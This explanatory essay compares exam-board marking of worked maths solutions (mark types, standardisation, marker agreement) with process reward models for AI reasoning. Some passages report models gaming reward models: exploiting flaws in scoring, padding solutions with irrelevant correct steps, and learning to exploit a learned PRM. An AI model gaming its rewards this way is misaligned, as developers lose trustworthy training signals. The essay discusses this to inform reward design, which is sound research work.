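# What the marking of worked exam solutions can teach the design of process rewards for AI reasoning

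## How exam solutions are marked and how AI reasoning steps are rewarded

Public mathematics exams give credit for working as well as for answers. A trained marker awards marks using a mark scheme, which lists what earns each mark on a question. AI reasoning models are language models that write out a solution in steps before answering. Their developers can similarly score the steps as well as the result, which they call process supervision. They usually use the scores either to pick the best of several candidate solutions or as a reward, the number that training adjusts the model to raise.

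The comparison could fail because exam marks measure a person's ability without changing it, whereas rewards change the model that receives them. The model can therefore learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring.

### One maths script in England

Four exam boards set and mark England's GCSEs, which most students take at 16, and A levels, which most take at 18. Ofqual (2025), the regulator that oversees the boards, counted more than 17 million scripts (completed question papers) in the summer of 2025 and about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. A four-mark question from a GCSE paper that the board AQA set in June 2024 illustrates the process. The student has to take nine lots of 25p from £10 and find how many times 60p goes into what is left. Nine times 25p is £2.25, which leaves £7.75, so the answer is 12, with some change.

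Work on a paper and its mark scheme typically starts more than a year before the exam. According to the introductory note in AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), the board's Lead Assessment Writer prepares the scheme, and a panel of subject teachers considers it together with the questions. The final scheme gives this question three marks for method (multiplying, subtracting, dividing) and one for accuracy.

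Students sit the paper while the mark scheme is still a draft. Andrew Taylor, who heads the maths curriculum team at AQA, describes the difficulty as a gap between the solutions the scheme's writer expects and the ones students produce. An expected solution that never appears wastes only a little drafting. Solutions that deserve credit but that nobody foresaw are more worrying, so senior examiners spend days after the exam reading real scripts and adding such solutions to the scheme.

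The published scheme for the 60p question includes five marked sample answers. In one, the student wrongly writes 9 × 25 = 250, then starts from £2.50, adds ten lots of 60p and two more, stops at £9.70 and answers 12. The answer is right by luck, because the 25p error doesn't change how many 60ps fit. The student gets all three method marks but not the one accuracy mark, which requires 12 "with no errors in working".

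Before anyone can award those marks, the markers have to agree on what the scheme means, a stage the boards call standardisation. The fullest public outline is Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), which drew on visits to and interviews with seven boards, though details will have changed since. A small senior team first meets to mark a selection of real scripts, agree a definitive mark for each, and finalise the mark scheme in light of what students wrote. Some of the agreed scripts become practice material and others a qualifying test. Where marking happens on screen, the team also keeps some back as seeds, which the software later places unannounced among a marker's work to check their marking.

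The other markers then train on this material. *Online standardisation*, a study that combined observation and interviews with a survey of 12,681 examiners, divides the online version into up to three phases: familiarisation, practice and qualification. AQA's *Information for examiners and moderators* describes a system in which markers mark and annotate real scripts before seeing the senior examiners' marks and the reasons for them. A team leader discusses the differences with each marker and clears them to start if their marking is in line with the standard. OCR's *Marking* describes much the same sequence at another board, ending with a test on a further set of scripts.

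In *Inside the exams factory*, the journalist John Dickens describes warehouses where staff remove the spines from exam papers and machines scan up to 4 million sheets an hour. He reports that nine in ten examiners mark online. Ofqual's *Lesson plan in HTML format* (2026) explains to pupils that the boards normally split each scanned paper into questions, so that one examiner marks the same question for many students. The person who marks the 60p question does not know the student's name or school, and normally sees little else that the student wrote. Dickens cites an earlier Ofqual finding that splitting papers in this way can reduce the halo effect, in which a marker's impression of one answer affects their judgement of the next.

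The marker reads the whole answer, finds the multiplication, the implied subtraction and the count in 60ps, and enters three marks. If an answer fits nothing in the scheme, the marker refers it to a senior examiner. The board checks the marking throughout. If a marker gives a seed a very different mark from the definitive one, the board may pause or stop the marker for retraining and may correct their earlier marking, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026).

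The marks for each question then go into a total for the paper. In 2014 the boards' staff still checked the sums on paper-marked scripts by hand, and for on-screen marking two boards looked again at scripts with a zero on any question, in case the examiner had missed an answer written in the wrong place. Senior examiners recommend grade boundaries once marking is nearly complete, and each student's grade then follows from their mark, as *How GCSE and A level grading works* sets out. The 60p question contributes three marks to the total, and which lines earned them does not affect the grade.

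### One AI solution

Suppose a language model meets the same question and writes three steps:

1. 9 × 25 = 250.
2. 1000 − 250 = 750.
3. 750 ÷ 60 = 12.5, so the answer is 12.

The simplest way to score this is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A program extracts the 12, compares it with the reference answer and returns 1. Nobody has to judge the working, and the check takes almost no compute, which largely explains its popularity. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) credit rule-based checks like this with substantial progress in mathematical reasoning and code generation.

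An outcome reward would give the solution in this example full reward despite its false first line, for which the examiner withheld a mark. Outcome rewards have a different weakness on hard problems. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, even if some attempts got much further than others.

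Process supervision needs labels for the steps, and the most direct source is people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers read model-written solutions and labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. A language model can also do the labelling. *PRO-Step* (2026), on models that answer questions using a search tool, took its labels from QwQ-32B. When the research team labelled 50 solutions by hand under the same criteria, their step labels agreed with QwQ-32B's 84% of the time.

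Monte Carlo labelling dispenses with judging the step altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which a computer can estimate by trial. Starting from the step in question, a model writes N separate continuations through to a final answer. The label is the fraction of them that reach the reference answer:

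$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Here $a_j$ is the final answer of continuation $j$, $a^*$ is the reference answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues used N = 8. If six of the eight continuations after "9 × 25 = 250" end in 12, because the slip happens to do no harm, the label is 6/8, or 0.75. If the model had written "9 × 25 = 125" instead, the remainder would have been 875 and the answer 14, so a continuation would normally have to notice the slip to reach 12. If one of the eight does, the label is 0.125. The two slips are the same kind of arithmetic error, but the first label is six times the second.

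Wang and colleagues call this fraction the soft estimate. They also define a hard estimate, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. They trained on the hard estimate for convenience, though in the example it would label both slips as good steps. The soft estimate is also subject to sampling error. With eight continuations, an estimate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.15. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticises existing methods for often reducing such limited evidence to a single number, and proposes a model that also predicts how reliable its own score is.

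Whatever their source, the labels are used to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores the steps of a solution. The model takes in the problem and the steps so far, and training moves its prediction for the latest step towards that step's label. The trained model can then score unlabelled solutions. An examiner can see the whole answer before awarding any marks, but a standard PRM scores each step using only the problem, that step and the earlier ones, so it cannot use later working to interpret an unclear line.

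The scores can then be used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to one problem and the PRM picks the one with the highest score. This requires reducing each solution's step scores to a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, and Wang and colleagues take the lowest. *FunPRM* (2026), which applies the idea to computer programs and treats each function as a step, takes the average. For step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the three rules give about 0.16, 0.2 and 0.67. Under the product or the minimum, a single bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Averaging is closer to an exam total, where a bad line loses its own marks but good lines elsewhere still count.

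Alternatively, the scores can serve as rewards. The model in training then receives a reward after each step, instead of a single outcome reward at the end of the solution. The PRM is itself a learned model, so it makes mistakes, and these do more harm when its scores are used as rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back the vulnerability to gaming that programmed answer checks had removed.

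### Three meanings of a step label

To call a step "correct" can mean at least three things, and research papers do not always make clear which they intend.

Local validity is whether a step follows correctly from the earlier steps it uses, whether those are right or wrong. Prefix correctness is whether everything up to and including the step is free of error. Step value is the probability that a solution continued from this step reaches the right answer, and it is the quantity that Monte Carlo labelling estimates. The three-step solution above comes out differently under each, with invented but plausible figures for step value:

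| Step | Local validity | Prefix correctness | Step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 25 = 250 | Wrong | Wrong | 0.75 |
| 1000 − 250 = 750 | Right | Wrong | 0.875 |
| 750 ÷ 60 = 12.5, so 12 | Right | Wrong | 1 |

The examiner's decision on the first line matches none of the columns. The student earned a method mark for trying to multiply 9 by 25, although the result was wrong.

Local validity and prefix correctness always agree up to and including the first mistake, because no step has an earlier error to build on, and can differ only after it. Many datasets avoid choosing between them by recording only where the first mistake is, which is called first-error labelling. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* because, they argue, what counts as correct may become ambiguous after an error. They also warn that some papers use the name PRM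 for models that estimate step value, while their own predicts step correctness.

Step value can differ from both kinds of correctness at any point, in either direction. A false step may do no harm, as here, and a valid step may lead into algebra that the model rarely finishes. Unlike either kind of correctness, step value also depends on which model writes the continuations, so the same working can have a high value for a strong model and a low one for a weak model.

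Even careful labelling instructions can mix different meanings of a "correct" step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then labelled every earlier step correct and everything from that step on incorrect. Each label therefore records prefix correctness, or whether the solution is free of major mistakes up to that point. But their definition of a major mistake also included any step that would have to be undone before the correct solution could be reached, which is a judgement about where the solution is heading.

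### Early results and present use

That study by Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, was the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task, primary-school word problems. The two approaches had similar final-answer error rates, but among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a reasoning mistake when the model had trained against final answers alone, compared with 3.8% under the best process-based method. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, moved to harder competition problems and released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. When their PRM chose among many sampled solutions, its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems and 72.9% of 234 recent exam and competition questions. A reward model trained only on outcomes reached 63.8% on the 234 questions. Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to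 train the model that wrote the solutions. Wang and colleagues added that training step, using no human step labels, and raised one small model's accuracy on the same family of competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with an outcome-trained reward model raised it to 31.3%.

In 2026 research, process rewards mostly supplement outcome checks. Yang and colleagues describe learned reward models as useful when a correct response may take an unexpected form, or when it is hard to tell from the final result where the reasoning failed. The benefit is clearest on hard problems. *rePIRL* (2026) trained a small model on competition problems it could not solve. With outcome rewards, accuracy stayed low and barely improved for a long time, while a process reward model (PRM) gave useful signals early on. Gan and colleagues cite a system based on the same observation, which uses PRM feedback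 only when outcome rewards fail to separate the attempts in a group.

The evidence for replacing outcome reward altogether is weaker. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without human labels or reference answers. Training one 1.5-billion-parameter model with it gave 4% higher accuracy than training with a verifiable outcome reward. They found that training could still go wrong because the model learned to exploit the PRM, though less often and less severely than with a PRM trained on human labels. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also starts from the premise that PRMs trained to predict step value may give inaccurate rewards.

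The case for process scoring is stronger when there is no final answer to compare. Yang and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof's conclusion is known from the start, so checking the last line would not show whether the proof is valid. The system instead uses a model to assess the argument's correctness, completeness and rigour, and rewards the proof-writer for fixing identified flaws.

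## Deciding what each mark rewards

The student who wrote 9 × 25 = 250 in the 60p question kept all three method marks and lost only the accuracy mark. The mark scheme could separate the choice of approach from its execution because each mark has a type that determines what a student must show to earn it. Developers of PRMs must also decide what a step label rewards, and most have settled for a single judgement of right or wrong.

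### Method, accuracy and independent marks

Pearson's *General Marking Guidance*, printed in its A-level maths mark schemes, uses three types of mark. A method mark (M) is for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it". An accuracy mark (A) is for a correct result, and a marker can give it only if the student has earned the relevant method mark. An independent mark (B) is also for a correct result, but it doesn't depend on a method mark.

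AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), which trains teachers to mark like examiners, applies these mark types to short student answers. In one example, the scheme gives a method mark for the expression 6x and an accuracy mark for the answer 3.2. One student writes 6 × x = 38.4 and answers 6.4. The right-hand side must be wrong, since 6 × 3.2 is 19.2, but 6 × x earns the method mark, so the student scores M1A0 (one mark for method, none for accuracy). A student who shows no working and writes 6x on the answer line also scores M1A0. A third student writes 3x = 38.4 and gets no marks.

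The boards word the method mark differently. AQA gives it for a correct method that could lead to a correct answer. The fuller definition in OCR's *Mark Scheme for June 2025* (2025) requires the student to choose a suitable method and apply it in a way that shows they essentially understand it. Students do not usually lose the mark for numerical errors, algebraic slips or wrong units. Quoting a formula or stating an intention is not usually enough, because the student has to apply the idea to the problem.

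Definitions this general leave room for argument about particular errors, so boards settle some cases in advance. Pearson (2024), answering teachers' questions, says that students who solve a quadratic such as x² + 2x − 8 = 0 by factorising earn the method mark if they write (x + p)(x + q), where p times q is 8 or −8, and go on to give a value of x. So (x + 8)(x − 1) passes, although its roots are wrong, and (x + 5)(x − 3) fails. In mechanics, leaving out g (the acceleration due to gravity) when resolving forces is an accuracy error, but leaving out the mass is a method error. That ruling seems hard to derive from a general definition of "method". It is a convention, and it is useful because different markers will reach the same decision.

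An accuracy mark normally depends on its method mark because students can reach a correct number by luck or by a wrong method. OCR never allows M0A1, an accuracy mark without its method mark. Some method marks also depend on earlier ones, which AQA writes as M1dep and Pearson as dM. In another of AQA's examples, the scheme gives a method mark for 2x³, a dependent method mark for x³ = 3.375 and an accuracy mark for 1.5. A student who writes 2x³ = 6.75 and answers 0.945 gets only the first method mark. A student who writes x³ = 3.375 straight away gets both method marks, since that equation implies the expression 2x³.

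That second student then answers 1.125, apparently by dividing by 3 instead of taking the cube root. Many teachers would call this a misunderstanding rather than a slip, but typed marks separate the two only where the scheme's writer chose to. This scheme has no method mark for taking a cube root, so the student loses only the accuracy mark.

Independent marks suit facts and short results. For a circle with centre (−7, 4) and radius 6, AQA's scheme gives one B mark for the centre and one for the radius. A student with the right centre and a radius of 36 gets one mark. A student who gives the centre as (7, −4) gets no mark for the centre, even though the marker can see a correct method.

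### Missing working, later errors and reasoning

Students often skip lines, and a marker then has to decide whether the answer implies the method. AQA gives the example of solving 2(8d − 3) = 5(3d − 7), which has two method marks and an accuracy mark for d = −29. A student who writes only "−29" gets all three marks. If the question had said "show that" or "you must show your working", the same answer would have earned none.

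Other boards are less generous. At A level, Pearson sometimes lets a correct answer imply the method on questions worth one or two marks, but on longer questions its markers need to see enough working to identify the method. In Scotland, a correct answer without working earns nothing unless the marking instructions for that question make an exception. A Pearson scheme reposted by Physics & Maths Tutor encourages students to write more by giving the method mark to those who quote a correct formula and try to use it, even if they substitute the wrong values. Students can still earn the mark through correct working without quoting the formula, but any mistake may then lose it.

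Two abbreviations determine how far errors elsewhere affect a mark. "Correct solution only" (cso) means the student gets the mark only if their work on that whole part of the question has no errors. "Ignore subsequent working" (isw) means that mistakes after a correct answer don't lose the mark. Where AQA's scheme allows this, a student who reaches the correct answer, 28/240, and then wrongly simplifies it to 7/50 keeps the mark. An outcome reward based only on the last line would be 0. OCR makes an exception when the correct answer appears only as a step in a wrong argument.

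AQA also has a mark for reasoning (R), introduced with its current A-level papers. AQA's *The thinking behind great assessment* illustrates it with a four-mark question in which the equation 3x² + 4x + (2k − 1) = 0 has two distinct real roots and students must find the possible values of k. One mark is for stating that the discriminant (b² − 4ac) must therefore be positive. A student who doesn't state this can still do all the algebra, reach k < 7/6 and earn the other three marks.

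AQA's *A-level Mathematics 7357/1 Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2026) shows a reasoning mark working separately from the marks for technique. One question asks students to turn N = A × Bᵗ into a straight-line relationship, and the model solution has three lines:

1. ln N = ln(A × Bᵗ)
2. ln N = ln A + ln Bᵗ
3. ln N = ln A + t ln B

A student who omits the first line loses the B mark for taking logarithms but keeps the reasoning mark. If a student omits the second line instead, they lose the reasoning mark and keep the other two. Both students know the same log rules, but the examiners consider only the second omission too large a gap in the argument.

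Whatever types of mark they use, exam boards tell markers to mark positively, which means giving marks for what students show and not deducting them for errors or omissions. Pearson makes an exception when a student misreads a question, and deducts two accuracy or independent marks. Positive marking is safe partly because the mark scheme fixes what can earn credit, so a student gains nothing by repeating a correct line or adding true statements that don't help.

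Rewarding every correct step puts no limit on the total reward. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that models can exploit process rewards by producing excessive steps that are correct but irrelevant. Positive marking therefore carries over to AI only with a fixed list of things to credit, or some other cap on the total.

### A logarithm equation worth four marks

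Question 8 in Qualifications Scotland's *Mathematics Paper 1 (Non-calculator)* (2026), a Higher paper that students sat in May, asks them to solve

$$\log_2 x + \log_2(x+2) = 3, \quad x > 0.$$

The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so log₂ 8 = 3. Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), the marking instructions for the paper, give one mark for each of four stages, without M or A labels:

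1. Combine the logarithms: log₂(x(x + 2)) = 3.
2. Write the equation in exponential form: x(x + 2) = 2³.
3. Put it in standard quadratic form: x² + 2x − 8 = 0.
4. Solve to get −4 and 2, and keep only x = 2 because x is positive.

The instructions also show how to mark some commonly observed responses. Candidate F writes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\log_2(x(x+2)) &= 2^3\\
x(x+2) &= 8\\
x^2+2x-8 &= 0\\
x &= -4,\ 2
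\end{aligned}$$

The left side of the first line earns the first mark. The right side should be 3, not 2³. The line sets the logarithm equal to 8, which would make x(x + 2) equal to 2⁸, or 256, and x about 15. Candidate F then removes the logarithm but leaves the 8 unchanged, a second error that cancels the first. The remaining algebra is sound, and the quadratic matches the one in the scheme. Candidate F gets one mark out of four.

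Two of the notes to markers explain why. One requires each line to be equivalent to the one above it within a valid strategy. The other makes the last two marks available only if the student reached the quadratic by applying the rules in the first two stages. Candidates D and E both start from the false equation log₂(x(x + 2)) = log₂ 3. D goes on to the correct quadratic and E to a wrong one, with roots −3 and 1, and they get one mark each. Candidate A, who evaluates 2³ as 6 and gets the wrong answer, earns three marks because the later marks are still available after that kind of mistake.

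Awkwardly, the scheme can reward a student for leaving out a false line, because markers can credit only what is on the page. Another note allows the first two marks for x(x + 2) = 2³ on its own, with no logarithm line before it. A student who made Candidate F's error mentally and wrote only the second line, with 8 as 2³, could therefore get full marks by rejecting −4 at the end.

Qualifications Scotland credits solving a quadratic only within a valid solution, but AQA credits it as a skill in itself on a similar question. In AQA's *A-level Mathematics 7357/1 Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2023), students solve 2 log₁₀ x = log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀(x + 8). Two B marks cover the log rules, and a student can earn either by implication with a correct quadratic. The mark for solving the quadratic doesn't depend on how the student reached it, so a student who mishandled the logarithms as Candidate F did would apparently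 still earn it. The accuracy mark for x = 8 requires all three of those marks, and a final mark is for explaining why −4 is impossible.

### One label for different mistakes

A typical PRM label doesn't record these distinctions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, labels a prefix 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Candidate F's misuse of logarithms and Candidate A's 2³ = 6 would both get a 1, although the first is a failure to understand the method and lost three marks, while the second is an arithmetic slip and lost one.

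AI researchers sort errors by type mostly to describe failures, not to train on them. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs, has categories for knowledge, factual, computational and logical errors, but its task is only to find the earliest wrong step. *Grounding the Score* (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Pro to assign each wrong step in problems with images to one of five categories, and people checked a subset, but the training labels didn't include these categories. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) has a more detailed set of 21 classes, which its researchers drew up by reading failed solutions.

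The closest match to the exam distinction between M0 and M1A0 is in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025). Its "reasoning" category includes a wrong plan built from correct concepts, and its "calculation" category covers arithmetic or symbolic mistakes "despite a correct setup and plan". However, each failed response gets only one category, for its most critical mistake, and the paper's purpose was to compare languages.

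A finer scale can also make a label more informative. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) trained a PRM to predict PRM800K's positive, neutral and negative labels as numbers. This PRM consistently outperformed a classifier PRM built from the same base model and data. However, a middle value does not record what kind of fault a step has.

### PathFinder-PRM

In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did train a model, PathFinder-PRM, on typed errors. It distinguishes two kinds. Math errors are mistakes in arithmetic or algebra, misapplied formulas and invalid implications. Consistency errors are conflicts with the question, earlier steps or established constraints. In the 60p question, 9 × 25 = 250 would be a math error, and starting from £5 instead of £10 would be a consistency error.

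The model reads each step twice. On the first pass it receives the question Q, the earlier steps and the current step sₜ, followed by two blanks, which it fills with a plus or a minus for math (Mₜ) and for consistency (Cₜ). It fills both at once, so that neither verdict can influence the other. On the second pass it receives the same text with those verdicts in place and a third blank, for correctness. The probability it gives to a plus there is the step's reward, Rₜ:

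$$M_t, C_t = \mathrm{PRM}(Q, s_{<t}, s_t), \qquad R_t = \mathrm{PRM}(Q, s_{<t}, s_t, M_t, C_t)$$

Training this model required three labels per step. About 345,000 of the 400,000 training samples came from PRM800K. If humans had labelled a step positive, Pala and colleagues gave it a pass on all three labels. If humans had labelled it neutral, it got a pass on math and consistency but a fail on correctness. This treats every neutral step as free of error, although the human labellers had also used neutral for subtly misleading steps. The human label on a negative step did not identify the fault, so a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, classified it. The researchers discarded cases in which that model found nothing wrong. The other 55,000 samples had only Monte Carlo labels, and the researchers kept those where the language model's verdict agreed with the Monte Carlo label. Every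 label for a specific type of error therefore came from a model.

The two types do not correspond to method and accuracy marks. A student would often lose the method mark for misapplying a formula but not for an arithmetic slip, yet both are math errors here. The nearest thing to a method mark is in the third part of the labelling model's prompt, on efficiency, which tells the model to judge whether the step's idea is close to the best approach. That standard is stricter than an exam board's, which requires only a method that could work.

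The prompt also tells the labelling model to fail a wrong step on only one criterion where possible. A well-chosen step with a slip in it could then fail on math and pass on its idea, much like M1A0. But the paper defines the third label, which the reward predicts, as both error-free and optimal. By that definition, the same step should fail.

Pala and colleagues tested the model in three ways. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions in which a PRM must find the first error or confirm that there is none. PRMBench tests for subtler faults, such as circular logic and missing prerequisites. In guided search, a 7-billion-parameter model proposes eight candidates for each next step and the PRM picks one, and the score is the percentage of final answers that are right, averaged over six sets of problems. They also retrained the model without parts of the design:

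| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| One error label instead of two types | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Correctness label only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |
| PRM800K data only, full design | 65.2 | 65.0 | 46.9 |
| PRM800K data only, correctness label only | 64.9 | 64.4 | 45.0 |

The full model beat the strongest comparable PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on PRMBench (67.7 against 65.5) and in guided search (48.3 against 46.8). It lost on ProcessBench (69.5 against 73.5), though the Qwen model had more than three times as much training data.

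The ablations support typed labels less strongly than the headline scores do. With PRM800K data alone, PathFinder-PRM beat the previous best model trained on that data by 6.7 points on ProcessBench. The version with only a correctness label beat it by 6.4 points, so separating the labels added only 0.3 points. On the full dataset, separating them added about two points on ProcessBench.

The search result depends on very few problems. Using two error types instead of one added nearly three points to the average, but almost all of that came from the two smallest sets. It solved two more problems out of 30 on AIME 2024 and four more out of 40 on AMC 2023. On MATH, a much larger set, the version with a single error label did slightly better. Taking the most common answer from eight complete solutions, without a PRM, scored 48.0, almost the same as the full model's 48.3.

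### What a separate method label would need

The closest AI counterpart to a method mark may be in *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025). The model writes each step as a plan followed by its execution, for example "subtract the cost from £10" and then 10 − 2.25 = 7.75. A reward model scores the two separately. It is trained on Monte Carlo labels, based on five continuations from each plan and each execution. Each continuation from a plan includes a new execution, so a slip in the original execution does not lower the plan's label, just as a student's slip in execution does not lose the method mark.

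However, the label is still a step value. A sound plan will score badly if it leads to algebra that the model usually gets wrong, whereas a student with the same plan could earn the method mark by making a reasonable attempt. The system also uses these scores to guide a search for solutions, not to train the model that writes them.

A designer who wants to credit method as an exam does would first need a way to recognise a suitable approach. Exam boards have a known question, a list of expected solutions and senior staff who can rule on the rest. Pearson gives credit for any valid method unless the question demands a particular one. OCR notes that an unfamiliar correct method often looks like a wrong step followed by a right answer. This suggests that when a step in an AI's solution is labelled wrong but the final answer is right, someone should check the solution again before assuming the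 answer was lucky.

For school-level problems, a designer could write such a list, or have a model draft it and people check it. A hard problem may have no expected method, and judging whether an unfinished approach could work may be as difficult as solving the problem. In that case, leaving the method label blank would be more honest than forcing a yes or no.

The designer would also need rulings on borderline errors, like Pearson's on g and mass. Candidate F's first line could be a misunderstanding of logarithms or a careless merging of two lines, and two markers without guidance might well disagree about which. The label should also require an attempt to use the method, as OCR's method mark does. Otherwise a model could earn method credit by naming techniques it never applies.

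None of these studies shows that separate method and accuracy labels improve the training of a model that solves problems. PathFinder-PRM's results concern error detection and search. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) did train a small model with process rewards, but GPT-4o sorted the errors only after training. Models trained on process rewards alone often contradicted themselves, which the paper attributes to rewarding steps that look plausible individually. A consistency label might reduce these contradictions, but the study did not train with one.

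Some training methods reward different parts of a solution separately, though they divide it at different points. *GlobalRAG* (2025) has one reward for the plan and another for an exact match with the answer, on questions that need several linked searches. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) multiplies credit for the answer by credit for the steps, so a correct guess without reasoning gets only a basic reward, and good reasoning with a wrong answer loses most of its value. PAPO, a method described in the 2025 survey of reward models, uses its process score only to rank correct responses.

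The last two rewards make credit for the method depend on the answer, so a model that uses a sound method but gets the answer wrong earns little or nothing. A student in the same position would keep most of the marks, because exam boards make credit for the answer depend on the method.

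## Writing a mark scheme that markers can apply

Two markers may give a mark to different solutions even when the scheme's writer has decided what the mark rewards. They also need a scheme they can apply in the same way to answers the writer never saw. Exam researchers have looked for features of schemes that are associated with agreement between markers, but some of those features also make a scheme unfair.

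### Which features go with agreement

Bramley (2008), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, used marks from 38 exam papers that two boards set in 2006, in subjects from maths and physics to English literature. During live marking, team leaders re-marked a sample of each examiner's scripts. Bramley collected about 100 scripts per paper and compared the examiner's and team leader's marks on every item (a question or part of a question with its own marks), which gave over 114,000 pairs of marks. Bramley then calculated exact agreement for the 1,012 items with at least ten pairs.

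The study then compared marker agreement with features that someone without subject expertise could read off the question paper and mark scheme. The most basic was item type. An item is objective if the scheme gives the only accepted answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. It is points-based if the scheme lists what earns marks but the marker must find it in the answer and recognise other ways of expressing it. A maths question with marks for working would normally be points-based. Essays usually have levels-based schemes, which describe several standards of answer, and the marker chooses the one that fits best.

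Half of the one-mark items had agreement above about 99%. Agreement fell as the number of marks rose, roughly as if each mark were a separate decision with its own small chance of error. Bramley therefore compared items worth the same number of marks. For objective and points-based items worth up to nine marks, the results were:

| Feature of the scheme | Exact agreement, compared with items without the feature |
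|---|---|
| Only one accepted answer (objective, not points-based) | About 3 percentage points higher on one-mark items, about 10 on items worth five to nine |
| More valid points than marks | About 4 points lower on one- and two-mark items, and lower still on larger ones |
| Qualifications, restrictions or variants ("also accept", "only if") | On points-based items, 2 to 3 points higher, except on two-mark items; on objective items, slightly lower |
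| Wrong answers listed | Lower on objective items; also lower on one- and two-mark points-based items, perhaps by chance |

On one-mark items, the difference of about three percentage points meant disagreement on 3.3% of answers instead of 0.6%, more than five times as often.

One scheme with more valid points than marks is for a three-mark geography question on why Botswana has a higher death rate than the USA. It lists eight ideas followed by "etc". The marker has to compare each sentence of the answer with all eight and decide whether two sentences make the same point. Bramley did not code calculations for this feature, so the result gives little direct evidence about maths working. The closest evidence is a smaller study of GCSE maths and physics by Suto and Nádas, with around 50 scripts per subject. Bramley reports that they found maths markers were less accurate when a question had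 alternative answers and when the scheme allowed follow-through.

Bramley tentatively explains the mixed effect of extra notes. Marking a points-based answer takes thought, and a note on what to accept can settle a doubt. Marking an objective item is closer to spotting a pattern, and a marker scanning for the usual answer may miss a permitted variant. A marker could overlook a listed wrong answer in the same way. One French question asks on what occasion someone sent flowers. The scheme accepts the phrase for a wedding anniversary but rejects "anniversaire" alone, which usually means a birthday. A marker matching words could easily give the mark for "anniversaire".

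Notes and listed wrong answers are weak guides for anyone writing a mark scheme. They didn't improve the predictions of Bramley's statistical model once it included the number of marks, the item type and whether there were more points than marks.

Agreement was also higher when students answered with diagrams, formulas or equations than when they wrote two or more sentences, by about 6 percentage points among items worth two to nine marks. AI solutions usually mix equations with prose, and the prose may be harder to mark consistently.

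### How far to trust these results

These are correlations, and in some cases the causation may be reversed. Senior examiners might list a wrong answer because markers were already having trouble with it. Bramley also had to use some schemes that probably lacked the final changes from the standardisation meeting, so some items that seemed to have no notes may have had them.

The second marks were not independent either. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (AlphaPlus, 2014), a literature review for Ofqual, reports that the team leaders could see the marks they were checking. *A review of literature on marking reliability research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that a first marker's marks and comments bias the second marker, which makes agreement look higher than it is. The 99% figure is therefore probably too high.

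The bias may also vary between items. A team leader would probably correct an obvious mistake on a one-word answer but might let a debatable judgement stand, as Bramley suspects team leaders do with essays. If so, the real gap between objective and points-based items would be wider than the table shows.

Black, Suto and Bramley avoided this problem in 2011 by using seeds, which examiners marked without seeing the definitive mark. AlphaPlus reports that they largely confirmed the earlier findings. They also found that marking was less accurate when an answer was unusual, contained crossings-out or ran outside the space provided. Accuracy was also lower on items that senior examiners had discussed for longer or argued over more. A developer could treat such disagreement as an early warning. If the people writing a scheme can't agree on how to mark a few sample solutions, other markers probably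 won't either.

### An experiment with two versions of a scheme

Live data cannot show whether changing a mark scheme would change the marking. Child, Munro and Benton (2015) tested this in *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features*, using two questions with levels-based schemes from a GCSE English Language paper. They compared the scheme from the live exam with a version that kept the same descriptions of each level but placed the notes beside them, fitted the levels onto one page and put key terms in bold. The revised document was 10 pages long, down from 16.

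The researchers recruited 20 examiners who had never marked this exam paper, paired them by past marking performance, and gave the two examiners in each pair different versions of the mark scheme. Three withdrew, which left eight using the original and nine using the new layout. The same principal examiner trained both groups in four-hour meetings, and everyone marked the same 150 scripts.

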